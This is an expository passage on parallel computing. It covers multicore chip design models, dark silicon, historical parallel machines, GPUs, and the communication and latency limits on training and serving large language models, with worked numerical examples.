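A designer with a fixed amount of silicon can divide it into many small cores or a few large ones. A large core can run a single stream of instructions faster than a small one even at the same clock speed, because it uses its extra transistors to start several instructions at once, predict which way a program will branch, and keep more data nearby. The speedup from each additional transistor shrinks as the core grows.

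Hill and Marty put this into a model. A chip has room for *n* small cores, each with a speed of 1. A designer can merge the resources of *r* small cores into one larger core, which runs √*r* times as fast. Doubling the speed of a core therefore costs four small cores, and tripling it costs nine. If all the cores on the chip are the same size, there are *n*/*r* of them, and Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/√*r* + *f* × *r*/(√*r* × *n*))

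where *f* is again the parallel fraction. The first term is the time for the serial part, which runs on one core, and the second is the time for the parallel part, which runs on all of them.

On a chip with 256 small cores, a program with a parallel fraction of 0.9 runs 9.7 times as fast as on one small core. The speed-up is limited because the serial tenth still runs on a single small core. If the whole chip is made into one large core, the entire program runs 16 times as fast. With nine medium cores, each using the resources of about 28 small cores and running 5.3 times as fast as one of them, the speed-up is 26.7. Under the square-root rule, the best result comes when the serial and parallel parts take the same time, as they do with cores of this size.

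The cores can differ in size. Suppose the designer makes one large core from 100 small ones and keeps the other 156. The large core runs the serial tenth ten times as fast as a small core could. In the parallel part all the cores work together, with a combined speed of 166. The speed-up is 65, well over twice what nine medium cores achieve. Hill and Marty also consider a "dynamic" chip, which could fuse all its cores into one for the serial part and split them up again for the parallel part. It would reach a speed-up of 102 on the same program.

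| Use of the 256 small cores' resources | Speed-up at *f* = 0.9 | Speed-up at *f* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 small cores | 9.7 | 72 |
| One large core | 16 | 16 |
| Equal cores of the best size | 26.7 | 80 |
| One large core and many small ones | about 65 | 166 |
| Cores that fuse and split | 102 | about 223 |

A large core that takes the area of 100 small cores has only a tenth of their combined throughput. It is still worthwhile because serial stretches would otherwise run on one small core while the rest of the chip sat idle. Hill and Marty find that the advantage of including a large core grows with chip size. With room for 1,024 small cores and a parallel fraction of 0.975, the best design uses a third of the chip for one large core and reaches a speed-up of 364.5, compared with 102.5 for the best design with equal cores.

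These results depend on the square-root rule, which comes from experience with chip area. Power rises faster with speed than area does. Among 20 Intel and AMD processors of a single generation, the most efficient designs followed a curve in which power rose roughly with the cube of speed. A small Atom core at one end of the curve drew about 1.9 watts, while a core of Intel's fastest desktop chip at the other end drew about 31 watts at a little over twice the clock rate. Under a strict cube rule, a chip with the power budget of 256 small cores could run a single core only 6.3 times as fast as a small one, which is worse than keeping the 256 small cores when *f* is 0.9. Medium cores would still be best, but they would be smaller and more numerous than under the square-root rule. The best set of equal cores would be 18, each 2.4 times as fast as a small one, with a speed-up of 16.

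The model also keeps Amdahl's simple division of the work and leaves out the time lost moving work between cores. Hill and Marty say that their equations also omit the scheduling problem that arises on real chips with unequal cores. Manufacturers have nevertheless built such chips. Most phone processors combine large and small cores, mainly to save battery power by running light tasks on the small ones. Cores that fuse remain a research idea, although current processors get a milder effect by raising the clock rate of one busy core when its neighbours are idle.

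### How many cores a chip can use

If the voltage no longer falls, a chip may hold more transistors than its power limit allows it to switch on at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off dark silicon. An influential projection from the early 2010s estimated how much dark silicon there would be and how much speed extra cores could still add.

The projection started from a four-core, 45-nanometre Intel chip on sale in 2008 and followed five further generations down to 8 nanometres. It held the area of the cores at 111 square millimetres and their power at 125 watts. Its inputs were forecasts of transistor speed and power, and measured trade-offs between a core's speed, size and power consumption. The modellers searched for the best chip for each of twelve highly parallel test programs, with parallel fractions between 0.75 and 0.9999. They allowed equal cores, one large core among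 small ones, and both kinds of changeable core, in versions resembling ordinary processors and versions resembling graphics chips.

Doubling performance with each generation would have made the last chips 32 times as fast as the first. The best designs averaged a speedup of 7.9 times under the industry's optimistic forecast for transistors and 3.7 times under a more cautious one. At 8 nanometres, as much as half of the chip might have to stay switched off.

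When the modellers raised the parallel fraction to 0.99 but kept the power limit, most programs still sped up by a factor of only about 15. When they left the programs unchanged and raised the power to 500 watts, eight of the twelve sped up by a factor of no more than 10. Neither more parallelism nor more power would therefore have restored the old rate of progress on its own. The best chip for all the programs together had 442 cores, but 35 cores were enough for 90 per cent of its speed.

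The modellers chose assumptions that favoured many cores, such as perfect division of the parallel parts and no delay for coordination, and their model always overestimated performance when checked against published measurements. The result is therefore hard to dispute as an upper limit for those programs on a chip of that size and power. It is less relevant to a program with far more parallel work, or to a buyer who will pay for a bigger and hotter chip. The modellers also pointed out that a chip can get round the limit by using its scarce power on specialised units, because a circuit built for one kind of calculation can be up to a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose core.

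### Machines built from many processors

Researchers had tried using many slow processors long before limits on power consumption forced the industry to do so. Each of Gustafson's 1,024 processors at Sandia was a modest but ordinary computer with its own memory. They came close to their full combined speed only when the problems grew with the machine. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used much smaller units and took the idea from the brain.

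Daniel Hillis was a doctoral student at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Neurobiology and fast computing*, he recalls that computers were thousands of times too slow for what the AI researchers wanted to do. Most people took Amdahl's argument as proof that adding processors would not help, and they had seen machines with six processors fail to run six times as fast. Hillis knew from neurobiology that neurons take milliseconds to fire, far longer than a transistor takes to switch. Yet people could recognise faces much faster than computers of the time. He concluded that the brain makes up for its slow neurons by having so many of them, and that a machine for AI should have a great many simple processors with flexible connections between them, even if Amdahl was right about computing in general.

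The brain's limit of about a hundred steps in a row supports Hillis's argument about recognising faces. Other parts of intelligence may need more steps in a row, so this example isn't enough to support his broader claim that AI is an exception to Amdahl's law.

Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build a computer called the Connection Machine. The first model, from the mid-1980s, had up to 65,536 processors. Each had its own small memory and worked on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. A separate computer broadcast each instruction, and the processors either carried it out simultaneously on their own data or skipped it. A network let any processor send a message to any other. The design suited tasks such as comparing an image with itself at every point, but it could not speed up a calculation that the processors could not share.

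Later models moved away from the original design. In 1987 Thinking Machines added a floating-point chip for every 32 of the one-bit processors, because its scientific customers needed decimal arithmetic. The 1991 model replaced the one-bit processors with fewer, far faster standard microprocessors. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994, but this is weak evidence about the design, because it relied heavily on American defence research money that was then shrinking. The change of processor is better evidence, because mass-produced microprocessors were getting faster every year, and a machine with thousands of them no longer had to give up speed on each chain of steps to do a large total amount of work.

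Designers of the largest computers returned to slower processors once power became the main limit. IBM's Blue Gene/L was the fastest supercomputer from late 2004 until 2008. By 2005 it had 131,072 processors, which ran at 700 MHz when desktop chips exceeded 3 GHz. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* uses the Blue Gene series as its case study in getting more computation from a given amount of power. These machines ran physical simulations that fill a large grid, the kind of problem on which Gustafson's processors had done well. Each processor was perhaps a quarter as fast as the best available, a much smaller reduction in speed than with the one-bit processors.

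Saving power was also a reason to use slow processing units in small machines. *Vision-Based Road Detection in Automotive Systems* proposes using many very simple, slowly clocked elements in a computer that finds the road in a camera image. The paper warns that the connections between the elements also use power, and that each element in a small device can perform only basic operations.

### Slow cores at Google

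A company that runs websites has more parallel work than a physicist, because millions of people send it independent requests. Around 2010, several researchers and manufacturers proposed that such companies fill their data centres with slow, efficient cores like those in phones. Hölzle, then a senior vice president at Google, explains the company's doubts in *Brawny cores still beat wimpy cores, most of the time*.

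Hölzle accepts that slower cores save energy. He estimates that a processor whose clock runs *k* times slower uses about *k*² times less power, so three cores at a third of the speed would match one fast core's throughput for a third of the power. But he objects that individual requests can take longer. Suppose a web service answers in one second, and half of that is serial work on one core. On cores that are three times slower, the serial half takes a second and a half, so the user waits two seconds even if the other half takes no longer than before. Programmers can try to split up the serial work, but Hölzle thinks their time can easily cost more than the company saves on hardware.

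Splitting a request into more pieces also makes a delay more likely, because the answer is ready only when the slowest piece is. If each piece has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay, a request with 10 pieces is delayed about 1 per cent of the time. Hölzle says that with 1,000 pieces virtually all requests would be delayed. If the delays are independent, the figure is 63 per cent, which is lower than he suggests but still far too high for a service that has to respond promptly.

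His remaining points are about cost. Every small server needs its own case, cables and network port, and its own copy of the operating system and of any large table that the programs consult. Programs are also harder to fit onto small servers without leaving capacity unused. Some parallel searches do more work when they are split into smaller pieces, because a piece without information about the others' progress may continue after the whole search has found what it needs.

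Hölzle still prefers several moderately fast cores to one core that is as fast as possible. But he finds a core hard to justify for general use once it is less than about half as fast as the better processors on the market. He bases this threshold on experience rather than measurement, and it depends on programs spending much of each request on serial work and on users noticing the wait.

Defenders of slow cores reply that a processor with four times the clock rate is often much less than four times as fast. When a core needs data that isn't in its own small memory, fetching it from main memory takes about as long for a fast core as for a slow one. For example, a task might take one second on a 750 MHz core, with half of that time spent waiting for memory. A 3 GHz core cuts the computing time from half a second to an eighth but waits just as long, so it takes 0.625 seconds. Four of the slow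 cores can finish four such tasks in one second, because they wait at the same time, while one fast core running the tasks in turn takes 2.5 seconds.

This is an exception to the rule that one fast unit is at least as good as several slow ones with the same total speed. The rule assumes that every part of a computation speeds up with the unit, but memory does not. The size of the exception depends on the program. Large cores fetch data before the program needs it, which works well when the program reads through a list in order and badly when it jumps around in memory. They can also switch to another task while one is waiting, and a fast core with four tasks to switch between would recover much of the lost time. The advantage therefore comes from having many memory requests under way at once, and using slow cores is only one way to do that. A single task with no parallel work still finishes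 sooner on the fast core, in 0.625 seconds instead of one second.

### Graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) use this way of hiding delays much more than ordinary processors do. Manufacturers first built them to compute the colours of millions of pixels, which mostly do not depend on one another. The same hardware also suits the multiplications inside a neural network, and most AI models now run on GPUs or similar chips.

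An ordinary processor core uses much of its area for fast local memory and for circuits that keep one stream of instructions moving, while a GPU core has little of either. The dark-silicon projection assumed that eight small GPU-type cores, with their shared local memory and room for 1,024 streams of instructions, would fit in the space of one Atom core, which was among the smallest that Intel made. A single stream runs slowly on such a core, but the chip stays busy by holding many streams ready and switching to another whenever one has to wait.

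Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, has 132 blocks called multiprocessors. Each contains 128 arithmetic units for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the chip has 16,896 in all, and they run at up to 1.98 GHz. Nvidia calls these units cores, but they cannot each run their own program as processor cores can. The chip runs streams of instructions, called threads, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, much as the processors of the Connection Machine did. When the threads in a group take different branches of a program, the group goes through the branches one after another, and some of its arithmetic units are idle each time.

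A multiprocessor can hold 64 of these groups, divided among four schedulers, the circuits that select which group runs next. Suppose each group computes for 30 cycles and then waits 450 cycles for memory. One group alone would keep its scheduler busy only a sixteenth of the time. With 16 groups, the scheduler always has one ready to run. No group finishes sooner, since each still spends most of its time waiting, but the chip completes sixteen times as much work in the same time. Across all its multiprocessors, an H100 can hold more than 270,000 streams at once, so a program with only a few hundred streams leaves most of the chip unused.

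The H100's design also follows the advice to specialise. Besides its general arithmetic units, it has 528 units that only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. With 16-bit numbers, these reach almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, about fifteen times what the general units achieve with 32-bit numbers. The chip uses up to 700 watts and has an area of 814 square millimetres, far beyond the limits in the dark-silicon projection. Its buyers have enough parallel work to make a chip of this size and power worthwhile.

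Nvidia's standard server for the H100 combines eight of these GPUs with two conventional processors. The conventional processors handle the serial work, run the operating system, prepare the data and send instructions to the GPUs. This arrangement resembles Hill and Marty's chip with one large core and many small ones, but spread over a whole server.

The processing units in a GPU are slow only by the standards of computer chips. Their clock runs at about a third of the rate of the fastest desktop processors. Faster clocks have never been the main reason GPUs became more powerful. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz. Its GeForce RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760, or 170 times as many, running at up to 2.41 GHz, which is less than double the earlier rate.

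## Models of communication: when units wait for one another

Amdahl's law and the models built on it mostly leave out the time that units take to exchange results. Training a large AI model is a useful test case because developers run tens of thousands of chips on one computation for months, and the chips have to exchange numbers at every step.

### Bandwidth, latency and distance

Moving data has two costs. The latency of a link is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. Its bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second once the data are flowing. The total time is roughly

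time = latency + size/bandwidth

Suppose a link has a latency of 1 microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second) and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. A message of 100 bytes takes 1.002 µs, almost all of it latency. A gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds, and the latency is negligible. An engineer can double the bandwidth by laying a second link beside the first, but a short message will still take almost as long as before.

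Distance sets a minimum for latency. In one cycle of a 1 GHz clock, light travels 30 centimetres, and signals in wires travel less. At 6 GHz, light travels only 5 centimetres per cycle. Crossing a 100-metre hall takes light more than 300 cycles at 1 GHz, so adding units to a machine also lengthens the trips between them. Signals between neurons have travel delays too, and move far more slowly. In computers, electronics add to the delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, put the latency of a single message over InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, at about 1 µs. An H100 can perform almost a billion 16-bit operations in that time.

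### Why traffic overtakes arithmetic

A weather simulation might use a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, where updating each point requires the values of its neighbours. With 1,000 units, each unit gets a block of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million points, and exchanges values for the 60,000 points on the block's six faces. With a million units, each gets 1,000 points and exchanges 600 values. Each unit then does a thousandth of the arithmetic but still exchanges a hundredth of the values. If more units are added and the links stay the same speed, the units eventually spend most of their time waiting for one another.

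Matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, behaves the same way. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *d* rows and columns takes *d*³ multiply-adds (a multiplication and an addition each), but the chip only reads two tables and writes one, which is 3*d*² numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the arithmetic and the memory transfers take equal time when *d* is about 896. If engineers cut the tables into much smaller pieces to use more chips, each chip has to wait for its own memory, in addition to any time it spends waiting for other chips.

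### Four ways to divide a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps. At each step, the chips run the model forward over a batch of text and measure its errors. They then work backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the errors. They use it to change all the parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the new values. The forward run takes the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and the backward run takes another 4, for a total of 6.

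Engineers divide this work in four ways, and usually combine several:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups add up their gradients before each update.
- Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer among several chips, which combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different stretch of consecutive layers. Each chip passes its output to the one that holds the next stretch.
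- Expert parallelism spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, and each token goes to the chip with the sub-network that the model picks for it.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, used 4,096 GPUs, the product of its 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

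If a whole batch moves through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage works at a time, and each stage's chips are idle for seven-eighths of the run. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the stages. With *S* stages and *m* pieces, the idle share is (*S* − 1)/(*S* − 1 + *m*), or 18 per cent for 8 stages and 32 pieces. A newer schedule fills the remaining idle time with parts of the backward calculation that no other stage is waiting for. It needs at least 2*S* − 1 pieces, and smaller pieces mean smaller multiplications, which leave the chips waiting for memory again.

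### Adding one number across many chips

In data and tensor parallelism, each chip ends up with a partial sum and needs the total over all chips. The minimum traffic follows from a short argument. Suppose *N* chips hold one number each, and each message carries one number, the sum that its sender has accumulated so far. The first chip to obtain the total must have received, directly or through others, the numbers of the *N* − 1 other chips. This takes at least *N* − 1 messages. The remaining *N* − 1 chips still lack the total, and each of them must receive at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(*N* − 1) messages, and each chip receives on average

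2(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers

Four chips need six messages, an average of 1.5 each, and a thousand chips average 1.998 each. When the chips have a long list of numbers to add up, each one collects the total for a different part of the list, so they share the traffic equally. Switches that do the adding inside the network can cut the amount of data the chips must receive by about half.

This traffic per chip rises toward 2 as *N* grows, while the arithmetic per chip falls. If a developer doubles the number of copies of a model and keeps the batch the same size, each copy processes half as much text but still receives about two numbers per parameter. Tensor parallelism can reduce the traffic per chip as well, if engineers split a layer's table of parameters along both its rows and its columns. With four times as many chips, each chip then has a quarter of the arithmetic and half of the traffic.

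In a simplified calculation that counts only network traffic, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a large cluster should expand all its methods of parallelism together as it grows. For 16 times as many chips, the best plan uses 4 times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much of both data and pipeline parallelism. Traffic per chip still grows relative to arithmetic, but more slowly than if the cluster expanded only one method.

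### The shortest possible training run

None of these methods removes the two chains of dependencies in training. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch needs the parameters that the previous batch produced. Together, these chains set a minimum time for the run, equal to the number of steps times the number of operations that must run in sequence in each step times the latency of one operation.

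Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work this out for a simplified transformer with *L* blocks, each containing two matrix multiplications. Going forward and then backward takes 4*L* multiplications in a row. They assume 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio from DeepMind's 2022 study of how to get the best model from a given amount of computing. A model with *P* parameters and a batch of *B* tokens then needs 20*P*/*B* steps. If each multiplication, including the exchange of results, takes at least a time *t*, the run takes at least

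(20*P*/*B*) × 4*L* × *t* = 80*PLt*/*B*

The smallest multiplications they timed on an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU before the H100, took about 4.5 µs, however little arithmetic was involved. They allowed about the same time again for the network and set *t* at 9 µs. With 100 blocks, a step takes at least 3.6 ms.

For a model with a trillion parameters and batches of 4 million tokens, the run has 5 million steps and a minimum time of five hours. Current developers are far from this limit. In a typical large run, one multiplication on one GPU takes a millisecond or more, a few hundred times the minimum. But a larger model needs more text, and so more steps. At about 440 trillion parameters, the run has 2.2 billion steps, which take three months even with unlimited chips. This run needs 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 120P² for P parameters, a total of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

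This minimum corresponds to the depth in Brent's bound, with a delay attached to each operation. At this limit, chips spend the time starting multiplications and moving results, so faster arithmetic doesn't lower the minimum, much as a faster core doesn't shorten the wait for memory.

### Limits for a three-month run

As a run grows, utilisation, the share of its possible arithmetic that a cluster performs, falls well before the run becomes impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that finds the fastest way of dividing a run, and used it to find the size at which a three-month run falls below 80 per cent of the utilisation that a single GPU can sustain. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, that size is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s and 3 × 10²⁸ on the older A100s. The H100 reaches the threshold at a smaller size because its arithmetic improved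 more than its memory and links did.

They then repeated the H100 calculation with imaginary improvements:

| Hardware | Utilisation falls at |
|---|---|
| H100 servers on a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Links as fast as those inside a server between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Delays ten times shorter and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

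Shorter delays alone raise the limit by a factor of 5 and faster links alone by a factor of 20, but together they raise it by a factor of 2,500. If only one is improved, the other soon keeps the chips waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the combination may be unrealistic, because delays a tenth as long would be only a few times longer than the time a chip takes to access its own memory.

Hardware since 2024 has improved mainly in bandwidth. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with fast links, while a standard H100 server joins eight. Each GPU can exchange data twice as fast as an H100, but its arithmetic is about two and a half times as fast, so the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed has not improved. The gain comes from connecting more chips with fast links. Epoch AI notes that since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware.

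The estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred, because the limit varies with the square of the training time, the batch size, the number of layers and the delay. A run of nine months instead of three could be nine times as large. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. The calculation is also optimistic in that it ignores broken chips and leaves out part of the transformer's attention. Cost may limit training runs before latency does, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

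### Critical batch size

The most uncertain quantity in these limits is the batch size. If developers could double the batch whenever they doubled the training text, the number of steps would not grow, and neither would the length of that chain. Whether they can do this depends on how much a larger batch improves each step.

A batch is a sample of text, and the gradient from it is an estimate of the gradient over all text. When the batch is small, chance errors dominate the estimate, and doubling the batch lets the model learn as much in half the steps. When the estimate is already accurate, a larger sample changes it very little. The critical batch size marks the transition. In a model from 2018 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress per step is

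largest possible progress / (1 + critical size/batch size)

At the critical batch size, each step makes half the largest possible progress, so training needs twice the minimum number of steps. It also needs twice the minimum amount of text. Quadrupling the batch from there raises the progress per step to four-fifths of the maximum, so training needs 37.5 per cent fewer steps but two and a half times as much text.

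The limit on training runs depends heavily on how this size grows. The main simulation assumes that it grows with the sixth root of the total computation, so a run a thousand times as large can use batches about three times as large. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, which would make the batches for such a run about five times as large. According to Epoch AI, utilisation would then fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. A formula from the Chinese developer DeepSeek makes the batches almost ten times as large and raises the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic.

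Recent measurements support larger batches than older methods suggested. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, saved at different points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the critical batch size, the largest that did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The common shortcut of estimating the critical size from the chance variation in the gradient gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

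The curves for the two models were similar, although one has about seven times as many parameters as the other. Merrill and colleagues then retrained the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice during training as the critical batch size rose. The new run took 43 per cent fewer steps than the original and ended with slightly better predictions.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar test with 10.4 billion training tokens. Raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens reduced the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000. The loss, a measure of prediction error, changed by no more than 0.004, so even the largest batch was below the critical size.

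Even with larger batches, training on more text takes more sequential steps. *Power Lines* (2025) confirms that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of training text, and quotes Zhang and colleagues' exponent of 0.47. At that exponent, a hundred times as much text allows a batch about nine times as large, so the run still needs about eleven times as many steps. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those the limits concern, and extending the curves from a few billion parameters to the 15 trillion of a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run is a large extrapolation.

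### Training with rare synchronisation

Developers can also relax the rule that all chips must have the same parameters after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model on different text for many steps. The groups then average their changes to the parameters since the last shared version and use the average to update that version. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that this cut communication by a factor of more than 100. In many settings, the models also predicted text better than models from ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

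The saving is largest between distant sites. If two sites 1,000 kilometres apart each have a copy of a trillion-parameter model and combine gradients at every step, with two bytes per number, each has to receive 2 terabytes per step. The transfer takes 16 seconds over a link of 125 gigabytes per second, but only an average of 0.16 seconds per step if the sites communicate a hundred times less often. Latency matters even more for the choice of method. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cover the distance in glass fibre, so tensor parallelism across the two sites, with an exchange after each of the 400 multiplications in the earlier example, would add at least 2 seconds to a step that could otherwise take 3.6 milliseconds.

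The first versions of DiLoCo still made every group wait for the slowest one. At Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step in the background. A central program combines the fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends the result back while the groups go on training.

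One test mixed two generations of Google's AI chips, so the groups ran at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the cluster spent 84 per cent of its time on useful work. When it went ahead as soon as one group was ready, the figure rose to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4 because too few groups contributed to each update. Adding a short wait, which fitted into time the network had to spare, kept the cluster fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

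They also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for an ordinary synchronised system that can continue with fewer chips. The models scored about the same. However, they simulated the failures on a real system of only thousands of chips, and the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters. It is less certain whether models trained this way respond as well to later fine-tuning. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes that question as underexplored, while Douillard and colleagues report no harm.

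Synchronising rarely mainly reduces the bandwidth needed and the effect of failures. Within each group, layers and steps still run one after another, so the minimum training time falls only if the groups together can make good use of more text per step than one synchronised run could. The limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP assumes ordinary gradient descent, in which every step starts from fully updated parameters. DiLoCo doesn't meet that condition, so the limit does not strictly apply to it, but nobody has tested the method near that size.

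### The largest runs so far

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032. Informal estimates for the newest models are around 10²⁷ FLOP, but developers rarely publish the figure. When they disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training computation from its benchmark scores.

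Some developers already train across several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples, though this does not show that their clusters synchronised rarely. Limited electricity at each site is one reason to spread a run out. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus in 2030 could have enough power for a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a network of sites across the United States could support 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the links between them had enough bandwidth. A single campus might therefore run short of power at about the size where H100s on a standard network would start to spend much of their time waiting.

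## AI services in use: one fast answer or many slow ones

Once a model is trained, its operator has to decide how to share its chips among users. The same chips can generate a few answers quickly or thousands slowly, and the slow option produces far more text in total. Operators of leading models now sell both kinds of service, so their prices give some idea of what speed is worth.

### Why one answer leaves a chip idle

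A standard model uses nearly all its parameters, or weights, to compute each token. They don't fit in the small, fast memory next to a GPU's arithmetic units, so the chip has to read them from its main memory again for every token. The speed of these reads limits how fast the chip can generate an answer.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calculates a limit on how fast a phone can run a language model. Its example is a model with 8 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or 4 gigabytes (GB), on a phone that reads 77 GB per second from memory. The phone has to read the whole model for each token it writes, so it can write at most 19 tokens a second. Current high-end phones reach about that speed, and faster arithmetic would not increase it.

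An operator can use the idle arithmetic units by having the chip write several answers, or streams, at once. The chip then reads each weight once and applies it to the newest token of every stream in the batch. A user's question is easier to process than the answer because the chip can work on all the question's tokens together, as in training. Erdil (2025) estimates in *Inference economics of language models* that, for this reason, tokens a model reads should cost about a third as much as tokens it writes.

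### A worked example

The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 20 of the 80 GB of memory on one H100. Reading them at 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second takes 6.1 milliseconds (ms). The 20 billion operations for one token take 0.02 ms at the chip's peak rate. With a single stream, the arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.3 per cent of the time.

If the chip had to read only the weights, which all streams share, adding streams would take no extra time until the arithmetic took as long as the reading. This happens at about 300 streams by Erdil's formula. But each stream also has its own cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, and the chip has to read that too for every new token in the stream. The table assumes that each cache takes 0.1 GB, a plausible size for about a thousand tokens of text, and uses Erdil's rental price of $2 an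 hour for the GPU.

| Streams | Tokens per second per stream | Tokens per second in total | Rental cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 164 | $3.39 |
| 10 | 157 | 1,570 | $0.35 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 | $0.05 |
| 600 | 41 | 24,750 | $0.02 |

Going from one stream to ten slows each answer by only 4 per cent. At 600 streams the memory is full, and each answer takes four times as long as it would alone, but the chip produces about 150 times as much text per second.

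Longer texts make batching less useful. With 10,000 tokens per stream, each cache takes 1 GB and only 60 fit in memory. Each stream still gets 41 tokens per second, but total output falls to about 2,500 tokens per second. Erdil gives the real example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights take 244 GB. At 100,000 tokens of text, each cache takes 36 GB, so with just seven streams the chips read more cache data than weights.

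Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense models, because different streams use different sub-networks. If each token goes to one of 32 sub-networks, chosen at random, the chip reads about 3 per cent of them for a single stream and 64 per cent for a batch of 32 streams. Those 32 streams therefore share much less of the reading than they would in a dense model. The chip reads nearly all the sub-networks once the batch reaches about a hundred streams.

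Real services gain less from batching than these calculations suggest. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. In the example above, the same change would cut it by a factor of 5.

A single stream also runs slower than memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one answer at a time. Nvidia's small L4 GPU reached 81 per cent of its memory bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to the time the conventional processor takes to launch each small program on the GPU. At 27 per cent, the single stream in the table would write 44 tokens per second instead of 164.

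Operators also limit batches so that users don't wait too long. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 ms per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. When nobody is waiting for the answer, an operator can fill the memory with streams and accept a lower speed.

### Spreading one answer over many chips

An operator can speed up a single stream with tensor parallelism, since each GPU then reads only its share of the weights. But the GPUs have to wait for one another after each multiplication, as they do in training.

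Erdil first works this out with a simplified model. Each layer of a standard transformer has four multiplications in a row, so Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 320 per token. If engineers split each table of weights along both rows and columns, only about √*N* of the *N* GPUs have to combine any one result. Passing partial sums around a ring of that size takes 2(√*N* − 1) hops of about 1 µs each. The time per token is therefore

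time = 320 × 2(√*N* − 1) µs + (time for one GPU to read all the weights)/*N*

At two bytes per parameter, the weights occupy 140 GB. One H100 would take 42 ms to read them if they fit in its memory.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Waiting for other GPUs | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

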